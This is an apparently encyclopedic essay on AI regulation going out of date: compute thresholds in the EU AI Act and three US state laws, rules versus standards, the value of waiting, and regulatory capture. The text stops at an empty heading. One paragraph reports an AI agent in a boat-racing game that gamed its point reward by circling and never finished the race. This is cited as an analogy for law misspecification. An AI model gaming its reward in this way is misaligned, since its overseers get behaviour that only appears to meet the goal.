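# Future-Proofing AI Regulation: Whether Imperfect, Quickly Outdated Rules Are Still Worth Having

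## What it means for an AI rule to go out of date

Legislators write rules for a technology as they know it, and the technology then changes. A rule is obsolete when such changes mean it no longer serves its purpose well, and future-proof if it keeps working without amendment. Artificial intelligence has made this old problem worse because developers release new models every few months, while a statute can take years to pass and years more to amend. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether a rule that will probably become outdated is still worth having, or whether it does lasting harm by writing the wrong categories into law.

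The European Union's AI Act contains a clear example. It places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable of the models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Capability is hard to test, so the Act uses a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text current as of 27 July 2026), a model is presumed to belong to the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications a computer carries out.

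EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, when very few models had reached it, and it has not changed since. One of those models was OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the threshold and another 22 that it could not confidently place below it. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, was estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, 46 times the threshold. Some of these estimates are speculative, because developers often publish too little for a direct calculation. The count is also a minimum, since it leaves out more than a year of later releases.

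Whether this makes the rule obsolete depends on what the rule is for. Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the rule is meant to cover only models with such capabilities, a threshold that still catches models of GPT-4's strength in late 2026 is much too low. If it is meant to cover every model that could do large-scale harm, the same threshold may still be useful, because a model that was dangerous in 2023 does not become safe when stronger ones appear. The growing number of models above the threshold may only mean that there are more dangerous models.

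### Proxies and how they fail

The Act uses the number of operations as a proxy for danger, because operations are easy to count and danger is hard to measure. Legal philosophers have argued about such proxies for decades. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. He argued that the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, such as bicycles and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of a military truck that townspeople want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller's point, as Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), was that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself.

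For anyone regulating a new technology, the truck example matters more than the toy car. The problem with the toy car is unclear wording, which better drafting can often fix. With the truck, the wording is clear but the result is still wrong. Similarly, a threshold of 10^25 operations is about as clear as legal language gets, but it can still catch the wrong models.

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock name this kind of failure and ask what the vehicle rule might be for. If its sole purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, because it also keeps out vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, the rule is under-inclusive, because people can still carry speakers in by hand. The same rule can have both faults at once.

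A rule that people can follow is worth having even if it doesn't fit its purpose exactly. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, an example Winter and Bullock take from earlier work by Schauer, is over-inclusive because it prohibits careful driving at 60, and under-inclusive because it allows reckless driving at 40. "Drive safely" matches the purpose exactly, but every driver, police officer and judge has to work out what it requires. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule, because legislators fix its content in advance, and "drive safely" a standard, because someone has to judge its content later.

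Over- and under-inclusiveness therefore do not by themselves make a law bad. Winter and Bullock say governance misspecification occurs "when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics", meaning that the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrow the word "misspecification" from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The agent learned to score more by circling in one spot, collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats, and it never finished the race. A carelessly drafted law can fail in the same way from the day it passes. A law becomes obsolete when its proxy once worked but no longer does because the technology has changed.

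### Training compute and the laws that count it

During training, a model adjusts its parameters, the numerical values inside it, to a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, regardless of how fast they are performed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that developers use for training, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. Reaching 10^25 operations would then take about 53,000 such chips for a week, or about 4,000 for three months. In practice it would take more, since chips rarely run at their rated speed.

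Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best proxy currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they are misused or fail. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it without learning the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. Risk estimates and direct tests of capability would track danger more closely, but they are much harder to use, and a regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler still call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

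Four laws matter most here, and all of them use a compute threshold:

- **The EU AI Act** requires providers of models in the systemic-risk class to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure; the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.
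- **California's SB 53**, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.
- **New York's RAISE Act** uses the same two figures, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against California's 15 days.
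- **Illinois's SB 315** follows the same model and is the first to add compulsory independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

The European threshold is lower than the American ones and also more flexible. In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption that it belongs in the class. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and under the European Commission's *Article 52* it may argue that the model does not belong there. The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, based on the model's capabilities or impact. Officials can therefore correct some of the proxy's errors case by case. In the three states, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, whatever it can do, until the legislature changes the figure.

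### Drifting numbers and failing categories

A law of this kind can become outdated in two ways. The simpler is that training runs outgrow its compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be a fifth of the largest run's size a year later, and a twenty-fifth after two years. The states' higher threshold has had less time to fall behind. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still put the number of models above it at a handful, although Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

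A fixed compute threshold goes out of date not only because developers use more compute, but also because they learn to get the same performance from fewer operations and chips get cheaper. Winter and Bullock cite a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As more models rise above the threshold, the models just below it also become more capable, so the threshold becomes both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

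This makes it less clear whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as a reason to lower it, since they let smaller training runs produce dangerous models. They see reasons to raise it if experience shows that models just above it pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings smaller and smaller companies under duties meant for very large ones. Either way, updating the law only requires replacing one number with another.

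A rule can also go out of date because its category no longer captures what lawmakers meant to regulate. Training compute is the computation a developer uses to train a model before release. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also use extra computation while they answer, which is why Epoch AI would not infer o1's training compute from its test scores. If models' abilities come increasingly from computation at the time of use, no training-compute threshold, high or low, will pick out the right models. The same would be true if the danger came from large teams of small models, each well below the threshold. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had this possibility in mind when they advised lawmakers to provide for replacing metrics as well as updating their values.

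Failed categories are harder to repair than outdated thresholds, partly because they are harder to notice. Anyone with Epoch AI's data can see the number of models above a threshold grow, but developers of models outside the category file no reports, so a regulator may first hear of such a model when something goes wrong. Lawmakers must then agree on what to measure instead, which is as much a scientific question as a political one. They must also revise the legal text that depends on the old term. In SB 53, the definitions of "frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" all refer to "frontier model", so a new unit would require rewriting much of the statute.

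Replacing a rule's categories also tends to require a higher authority than updating its numbers. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks to it without new legislation, but only the EU's legislators can replace the class of general-purpose models. By the time they do, companies and agencies may have organised themselves around the old category and have reasons to keep it, which is one source of what legal scholars call entrenchment.

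The two kinds of ageing are not always distinct. The US had to keep updating the threshold in its supercomputer export limits during the 1990s, until buyers could link ordinary computers together and the measure itself no longer meant much.

### Three positions

One answer is to write laws that last. Supporters of this approach want technology-neutral wording, which describes a function or effect rather than naming a technology, and they prefer standards to numbers where possible. Their model is something like the Sherman Act, the 1890 US antitrust statute that declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal. Winter and Bullock make much of the case for this view. They advise lawmakers to use as few proxies as they can and to write the purpose into the statute, so that courts can use it to interpret ageing terms. But they also want frequent review and fast updating, and they accept that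 a scheme for regulating frontier models almost certainly needs a proxy like a compute threshold. Advocates of lasting law must show that drafters can find words general enough to survive the next change in AI but definite enough for developers to know whether they have complied. They must also show that the uncertainty this wording creates is less of a burden than periodic amendment would be.

Others hold that a law need not foresee future systems if it does some good now and lawmakers can change it later. Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as an initial filter that regulators use to choose which models to study more closely before deciding what precautions each one needs. Such a filter can be wrong fairly often without doing much damage, since a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and testing. Bommasani and colleagues similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".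 The legislature took the same position in its findings for SB 53, conceding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Defenders of this view have to show that such laws achieve something measurable before they go out of date, and that legislatures and agencies do revise them, reasonably soon and for the right reasons.

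The remaining position is that lawmakers should wait, or rely on general law in the meantime. Fraud, negligence and product liability law still apply when the defendant used AI, and they contain no threshold that can go out of date. Bommasani and colleagues observe that existing authorities may be able to address some AI risks without new AI-specific powers, and that early policy choices can be hard to change later. They use the second point to argue for considering safety early and do not conclude that California should wait, but someone who favours waiting can start from the same observations.

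Anyone who would rather wait and rely on general law also has a good deal to prove. General law mostly applies after the harm is done, and SB 53 concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over a billion dollars' worth of property, where compensation may come too late to help much. The case for waiting also assumes that lawmakers will know more later, but they may learn some of what they need, such as how often serious incidents occur inside AI companies, only if a law already requires companies to report it.

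## Theories of when to make a rule and how specific to make it

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a dilemma that writers on technology regulation still start from. While a technology is young, governments can change its course fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Officials could not remove the early ignorance by being more diligent. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects show only once people have deployed it widely and built economic life around it.

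Acting early and acting late both have drawbacks under the dilemma, so it gives no reason to prefer either. It depends on assumptions about time, knowledge and power that *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies and questions. For AI, the assumption about time looks the weakest. Developers replace their models so often that there is no single early stage followed by a single late one, and a regulator can know a lot about the chatbots of 2023 but little about next year's systems.

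Genus and Stirling complain that later writers quote the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's proposed response to it. He advised societies to prefer technologies they could correct, keep several technical options open, and avoid depending on a few very large installations, rather than rely on better forecasting alone. His advice was about choosing technologies, but it also applies to law. Legislators can reasonably pass a law before they know everything if it will be easy to correct, but they have more reason to wait if it won't.

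### How much detail to write in

How easily a law goes wrong depends partly on how much legislators decide in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that a rule costs more to write, because legislators must first work out the right speed limit or threshold, whereas a standard costs more to obey and apply. In a simple example, a rule costs 1,000 more to write than a standard and saves 10 each time someone uses it. The savings cover the extra cost after 100 uses, and a use includes every occasion on which a company asks its lawyers what the law requires. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when they can find out what the rule says at little expense.

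For the most advanced AI models, this supports a specific rule about who is covered and a general standard for the precautions they must take. Every developer needs to know whether the law covers its models, and a numerical threshold makes that easy to determine. Only the few companies above the threshold need to know which precautions are good enough, and nobody can yet write a reliable list of those. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators had passed by June 2025 roughly followed this approach, according to Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. It covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training and required them to take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster.

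Kaplow's comparison leaves out the passage of time. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, put it in. Their lawmakers choose a level of detail, *s*, to make this quantity as large as possible:

*N·V(s, ω) − F(s, λ, κ) − N·C(s, σ, κ)*

*N* is how often people apply the law, *V* is its value each time, *F* is the cost of making it, and *C* is the cost of deciding each case. The Greek letters describe the conditions the law operates in. *ω* is how fast the law becomes obsolete, *λ* is how difficult it is to legislate and amend, *σ* is how specialised the courts are, and *κ* is how complex the regulated activity is. More detail makes a law more valuable and cases cheaper to decide, but it also makes the law more expensive to write. Fon and Parisi's key assumption is that detail adds less value when the law becomes obsolete faster. Lawmakers should add detail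 until writing any more would cost more than it is worth in clarity and saved court time.

By Fon and Parisi's reasoning, frequent use and specialised courts justify more detail in a law, while fast obsolescence and difficult amendment justify less. Complexity can justify either, since it makes both drafting and judging harder. Fon and Parisi also consider a booming field, where people use the law more often but it goes out of date faster. These changes have opposite effects, so the best level of detail may go up or down. This applies to AI, although people often cite the result about obsolescence on its own as a reason to keep AI law vague.

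Fon and Parisi draw their evidence from European civil codes. The French code of 1804 has 387 provisions on contracts and sales but only five on torts, the law of accidents and other wrongs. They attribute the small number of tort provisions to the industrial revolution, which was making older, more detailed accident rules obsolete. The German code of 1900 has 30 provisions on torts, and a European draft of 2004 has 62. Property law also grew more detailed as it settled after the end of feudalism, from 194 provisions in the French code to 442 in the German one.

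These figures fit the theory but are a weak test of it. The number of provisions is a crude measure of detail, and France had barely begun to industrialise in 1804. Contract law moved the other way, from 387 provisions to 273, and Fon and Parisi have to explain this separately, by the wish to unify differing regional laws. They call their evidence anecdotal and warn against using it to tell today's lawmakers what to do.

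Their result about amendment is probably the most useful one for AI. A precise number is less risky in a law that officials can update quickly. By that reasoning, a numerical compute threshold is easier to justify in the EU, where the Commission can change it itself, than in California, where only the legislature can.

### What technology-neutral wording can do

Many lawmakers hope to avoid the choice through technology neutrality, a guiding principle of EU law since the late 1990s. It worked fairly well in telecommunications, where a 2002 EU framework applied the same principles to competing kinds of network and remained largely workable through the changes that followed.

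*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) examines whether being technology-neutral made the AI Act more durable. Ojanen read nine documents, including the Commission's 2021 draft, the final Act and position papers from governments, industry and civil society, and looked at the Act's scope, its capacity to anticipate risks and its enforcement.

Technology-neutral drafting kept the EU AI Act's definition of AI from becoming obsolete when chatbots arrived, but it did not do the same for the draft's structure. The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, and this covers older logic-based programs as well as machine learning. The draft that the Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI by its intended use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring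 or policing and few for the rest. That approach was neutral about technique, but it assumed that each system had a purpose its maker could name. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, before the draft had become law, and the model behind it could do thousands of things that nobody had listed.

Legislators fixed the draft by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. The French, German and Italian governments objected that the Act was supposed to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and industry groups made the same complaint. Ojanen agrees that the chapter departs from technological neutrality. But he concludes that the Act would have been badly out of date without it, and that a provision should be judged by whether it widens or narrows the law's reach as the technology changes.

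This seriously weakens the claim that neutral wording is enough. The drafters tried to be neutral but still built in an assumption about how people would make AI, which they could hardly have noticed before general-purpose models became common. But Ojanen's findings support the technology-specific chapter less than he suggests. He studied texts rather than results, and he treats wider coverage as a sign of durability, although a law can cover many systems and still put its duties on the wrong ones. The chapter that fixed the Act's scope also introduced its compute threshold, which is the part most likely to become outdated.

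Technology-neutral wording also shifts decisions from legislators to standards bodies. The Act states in general terms what high-risk systems must achieve, and private standards bodies, in which industry has a large say, write the details. Ojanen worries that this hides political choices in technical committees. He cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who in many cases prefers technology-specific laws because they go out of date, which returns the question to an elected parliament. The argument works only if parliament takes up the question again and the old law doesn't do too much harm in the meantime.

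### The value of waiting

If no wording can be relied on to last, lawmakers have to think about timing. Economists call the right to make an investment later a real option. For example, a company can't recover the money it spends on a factory if it misjudges demand, so it should consider waiting a year to learn more, even if it expects the factory to be profitable. Rinehart (2025) applies this idea to AI bills in *The Value of Waiting*. A legislature that waits can still act once it knows where the problems are, so a bill may not be worth passing yet even if its benefits exceed its costs. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, in addition to the general powers of consumer protection agencies.

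Parisi, Fon and Ghei published a formal model of the same idea in 2004. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, list four conditions under which its lawmakers should delay:

- the legislature cannot recover what it spends on making the law;
- the legal environment is becoming more certain;
- the value of having the rule is growing over time;
- the rule's immediate benefits are small.

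AI laws clearly meet the first condition. The second is doubtful, because lawmakers who wait a year learn about last year's models while new ones raise new questions. Whether the other two are met depends on the law. A duty to report serious incidents becomes useful as soon as it applies, whereas a detailed testing protocol may be worth much more once scientists have better tests.

Someone who holds an option on a share receives no dividends while waiting, and a legislature that waits similarly gives up the protection a law would have provided in the meantime. Rinehart writes as if this loss were small. He also argues that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which is hard to reconcile with waiting, since detection may depend on a law that requires reporting.

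*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* argues that lawmakers gain less by delaying a vague law than a precise one, because general wording already leaves room to adapt. Legislators who want to act early should therefore start with broad duties and add specific numbers later.

In Fagan and Khan's model, lawmakers are preparing for a crisis, such as flooding from rising seas, and their policy works better if citizens prepare too. Citizens invest less in preparation if they expect the policy to come too late, so the best date for it is earlier than it would be if their behaviour were fixed. Acting too early can still be a mistake, because the crisis may never come or the sea wall may end up in the wrong place. The model also assumes that citizens and lawmakers want the same thing, but an AI company that expects to lose money from a law might use advance notice to lobby against it or bring a release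 forward.

Temporary legislation is an attempt to act early while keeping the option to reconsider. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so lawmakers decide again with evidence the law has helped produce. Fagan and Khan trace this idea through work by Eric Posner and Jacob Gersen, who pointed out that a law's timing affects which groups receive its benefits and which bear its burdens. Later writers argued that experimental or step-by-step laws can do better than permanent ones because lawmakers can apply what they learn at each stage to the next. The theory supports early action when a law quickly produces useful information and somebody will review that information before the law expires.

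A sunset clause also shifts the burden of winning a majority from the law's opponents, who would otherwise have to repeal it, to its supporters, who must renew it. This helps if the main danger is that an outdated law survives. But a good law may lapse because the legislature was busy, and companies may put off spending money to comply with a law they expect to disappear.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators pass contingent rules now, with triggers and sliding scales. Duties would become stricter as models grow more powerful, and some provisions would take effect only if, say, AI causes large job losses. Companies would know in advance how the rules could change, and legislators would not have to guess what will happen. They would still have to choose the triggers, though, which are only proxies for what matters. A law that tightens when models pass a particular benchmark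 will fail if the benchmark stops measuring anything important.

### When the harm cannot be undone

The case for waiting treats the law as the irreversible investment. The technology may be irreversible too, in which case delaying a rule can also close off options. CGO's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* quotes draft US federal guidance that gives exhaustible resources and endangered species as cases where it makes sense to analyse a regulation as an option. In both, waiting too long can cause a loss that no later rule will reverse.

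Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, nobody knows in advance whether it will, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. They also assume that the damage rises with the technology's capabilities. A planner who cares about the whole economy should let a sector switch only when

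*immediate gain > μ × λ × η × expected loss*

where *μ* is the current belief that a disaster will happen at some point, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The loss includes both the continuing damage and the output that the sector could have produced with the old technology.

Each year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic. If the initial belief is 50 per cent and *λ* is 0.1 a year, ten such years bring the belief down to about 27 per cent. The planner therefore lets the safest sectors switch first and the others later. Faster growth of the new technology can make it right to adopt it more slowly, because the potential damage also grows faster and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

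Private companies bear only part of the damage a technology can cause, so without regulation they adopt it too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are not feasible, a government can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. Their model supports early restrictions only where the potential damage is larger than the benefit and hard to reverse. They caution that these conclusions depend on the model's assumptions.

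One of those assumptions is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Many people who oppose restrictions would dispute this, because they think we find out what AI does mainly by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning both by doing and by waiting, and still finds a case for regulation. It favors an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the pace of development that changes as evidence comes in. Such a limit works whatever the company's preferences and however it learns, so a regulator can use it without knowing either. The paper also says that, in hindsight, the pause on giant AI experiments called for in a 2023 open letter "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot.

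That judgement in hindsight is reasonable for the systems of 2023, but it is a weaker guide to later ones. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a single unknown fact about the technology, and every year without a disaster is evidence about it. With AI, each large gain in capability makes the risk uncertain again, so ten safe years with weak models are only slight evidence that strong ones are safe.

Regulators can also learn from small-scale tests. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a controlled setting, then use any test results to decide whether to allow its release. They prefer this to a tax because developers differ in how risky they think their products are, and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. Such a procedure may go out of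 date less easily than a fixed list of requirements, since it specifies how to investigate risks without having to name them in advance.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. Building this capacity takes years, they argue, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have fewer options than one that prepared. This is a strong reply to the view that keeping options open means doing nothing. Their approach still faces some of the problem of categories, because lawmakers would have to decide which companies must give the government information, and about what.

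### A worked example

These arguments depend heavily on a few quantities, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rule yields benefits worth 100 in its first year, and the benefit halves every year as the technology changes. Compliance and enforcement together cost 30 a year. The net gain is 70 in the first year and 20 in the second, and from the third year the costs exceed the benefits. If the legislature ends the rule after two years, the total net gain is 90. If the rule stays for eight years, the benefits add up to about 199 and the costs to 240, a net loss of about 41.

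The rule's cumulative net benefit stays positive for six years, so the rule still does some good overall if the legislature repeals it four years late. Rules do net harm when they last much longer than that.

Let *p* be the chance that nobody can remove the rule after two years and it stays for all eight. The expected value is 90 × (1 − *p*) − 41 × *p*, which is zero when *p* is about 0.69. So even a rule that loses half its value every year is worth making if its chance of getting stuck is below that level. The break-even chance depends heavily on how long a stuck rule lasts. If it lasted fifteen years, the loss would be 250 and the break-even chance would fall to about 0.26.

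Revision affects the rule's value more than anything else. Suppose the legislature can fully restore the rule's fit every two years, at a cost of 20 each time. Over eight years, four periods worth 90 each, minus the cost of three revisions, give a total of +300. Even if the rule would stay frozen for all eight years without these revisions, it would be worth making as long as there was at least a 12 per cent chance that they would happen.

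However, a cost of 20 is probably too low. Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, argues that past compliance reduces the benefit of changing a rule, so rules should be more stable than they would be if nobody had yet complied with them. Companies that have already spent money on meeting the old requirements may have to spend more to meet the new ones. If that raises the full cost of each revision to 70, the eight-year total falls to +150, which still beats ending the rule after two years. At a cost of 20, the legislature would do even better to revise every year, but once a revision costs more than 50, revising every two years is better.

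Next, suppose that no revision is possible but the early rule produces information worth 20, perhaps because lawmakers learn from companies' incident reports what to regulate next. If lawmakers can use the information even while the old rule is in place, the break-even chance of getting stuck rises from 0.69 to 0.84. If they can use it only once the old rule is gone, the break-even chance rises only to 0.73. So the information an early rule produces is a good reason to make one mainly when someone is free to act on it.

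Finally, the early rule may block a better one. Suppose a later rule, written with more knowledge, would be worth 150 in total, but the early rule is stuck in place and prevents it. The early rule then has to make up for that possible loss as well as its own losses. The possible loss matters more if the better rule was likely to arrive.

| Assumption | Break-even chance of getting stuck |
|---|---|
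| Original example | 0.69 |
| Stuck for fifteen years instead of eight | 0.26 |
| Information worth 20, usable in any event | 0.84 |
| Information worth 20, usable only if the rule can be removed | 0.73 |
| Better later rule has a 10 per cent chance of arriving | 0.62 |
| Better later rule has a 50 per cent chance | 0.44 |
| Better later rule is certain | 0.32 |

The early rule does even worse if passing any AI law at all satisfies the public and uses up the legislature's interest. The better rule then never passes, even if the early one ends on time, so the early rule gains 90 but loses the 150 that the better rule would have been worth.

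The example leaves out discounting and holds the yearly cost at 30, although a compute threshold that covers more companies every year would become more expensive. It also assumes a steady benefit, when the main purpose of a law on catastrophic risk may be to prevent one event that probably won't happen in any given year.

### The law really on offer

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who is sceptical of most AI regulation, defends flawed laws by asking what would replace them. He was answering three writers who accepted that catastrophic AI risk needs some targeted law but opposed New York's RAISE Act and an earlier California bill, SB 1047. They objected that the penalties were badly set, that state officials lacked the resources to enforce such a law, and that words like "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were unclear.

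Salib grants much of this but answers that nearly every law has vague terms and overstretched enforcers, so such complaints show only that the bill is imperfect. To justify rejecting it, the critics would have to describe a better law and give some reason to believe Congress would pass it. He thought they had done neither. The Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation, and he considered the average AI bill much worse than these two. If they failed, the likely result was "worse law or no law at all", and four years without a law is a very long time in a field that moves as fast as AI.

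In terms of the example, Salib is saying that the chance of the better later rule is close to zero. If he is right, the break-even point goes back up to about 0.69, and the early law is worth having unless it is very likely to get stuck. The comparison he insists on is correct, because a critic who measures a bill against an ideal statute assumes that the bottom row of the table describes the real situation.

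But even a small chance of a better law matters, and it matters more when the early rule might not be removable. If there is an even chance that the early rule can't be removed, its expected value in the example is about 25. A better rule worth 150 would then need only a one-in-three chance of arriving to make waiting the better choice. Rinehart and others who favour waiting would have to show that the chance is at least that high, and the general observation that lawmakers learn over time is not enough to show this.

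Salib says less about whether a flawed law can be removed. He notes that Congress could override the states if bad or conflicting laws began to spread, which would remove laws that state legislatures won't change or repeal. But he also expects Congress to do very little about AI safety, so it may not remove bad state laws either. If it did act, it might remove a state law that was still providing most of its benefits.

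Salib also expected other states to copy a well-drafted first law, since copying is easier than inventing an incompatible one. New York and Illinois did follow California's model. That spared companies conflicting duties, but removing the threshold of 10^26 operations from American law now requires action by all three legislatures or by Congress. Salib wants a law soon because AI is progressing fast, but that progress will also make these laws outdated sooner, so his argument is strongest for laws that someone can and will amend.

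## The argument that early rules harden, and the replies

Salib's defence of flawed laws depends on someone amending or repealing them later. Critics of early AI law doubt that anyone will. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes their case at length in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that the future needs protection from the law, whereas lawmakers usually ask how to keep the law from becoming outdated. He writes that each new law is "a wager that our current understanding is sufficient to regulate the future". He finds the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to comic books to chatbots, and the legislation tends to outlast the fear.

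An obsolete rule doesn't necessarily do much damage. If a compute threshold no longer identified dangerous models, it might only create some paperwork for companies. To show that early laws are worse than none, the critics have to explain how an obsolete rule becomes harmful and why nobody then repeals it.

### What legislators can know

Dickinson begins with an argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made against central planning. Writing a good rule for self-driving cars would take scientific knowledge of sensors and software, as well as knowledge of local roads and weather, how much risk different people accept, and how they weigh safety against convenience. Nobody has all of this knowledge, and some of it doesn't exist until a person has to make a choice. Collecting more data therefore can't solve the problem, even with AI to analyse it.

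Dickinson's example is alcohol. Researchers have long studied drinking, yet a draft federal report in 2025 found that a single drink a day raises the risk of liver cirrhosis and several cancers, while a National Academies review the same year associated moderate drinking with lower mortality overall. Dickinson asks how legislators can write wise rules for generative AI if experts can't settle that question. In his view, when legislators try, they turn a guess into a rule and punish anyone who departs from it.

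This is a good argument against laws that tell developers how to build or test their models. A statute that required a particular safety technique would write one guess about what works into law, and developers might have to keep using that technique after finding a better one. The argument is much weaker against a duty to disclose, which makes companies share knowledge that only they have. Some rules also don't need the full knowledge Hayek had in mind. Governments have set alcohol limits for drivers despite disagreement about the health effects of a daily glass of wine. Hayek's argument is also most persuasive when people bear the consequences of their own choices, but a company that decides how much risk to take with a dangerous model is deciding for strangers too.

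### Who shapes the rules

Legislators who know little about a technology have to ask the people who make it. This leads to Dickinson's next worry, regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome. A company has enough at stake in the wording of a rule to pay lobbyists and lawyers to influence it, but each voter has too little at stake to follow the details.

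Dickinson's main example is California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own bill before voters could approve the initiative. Some of the bill's language came from lobbyists and industry insiders. Industry groups won exceptions and favourable definitions instead of trying to kill the bill. The large platforms could also absorb the compliance costs more easily than small advertising firms. When California later set up an agency to enforce the Act, the big companies commented on its draft rules and hired former officials.

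Officials may have the wrong incentives even when no company has influenced them. Dickinson points to the Food and Drug Administration, which the public blames when it approves a harmful drug but rarely when it delays a good one, because nobody can name the patients the drug would have saved. An agency that licensed AI models would probably be overcautious for the same reason.

Capture can also make an outdated rule harmful. Suppose a compute threshold at first covers only the largest developers, who oppose it. As training gets cheaper, smaller rivals with less money for lawyers and testing cross the threshold too. The large developers have already paid to comply, so they may then defend the rule. The three American laws partly guard against this by reserving their main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, but the EU's systemic-risk class has no revenue condition.

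Dickinson admits that the privacy act "did meaningfully expand user rights", even though its targets helped to write it. An industry with this much influence would also probably not confine itself to shaping new regulations. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, and Dickinson himself cites it as special treatment for one industry. AI companies could lobby for similar exemptions from general law. If they keep growing while legislators wait, they will also have more money to fight any later law.

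### Whether agencies can keep rules up to date

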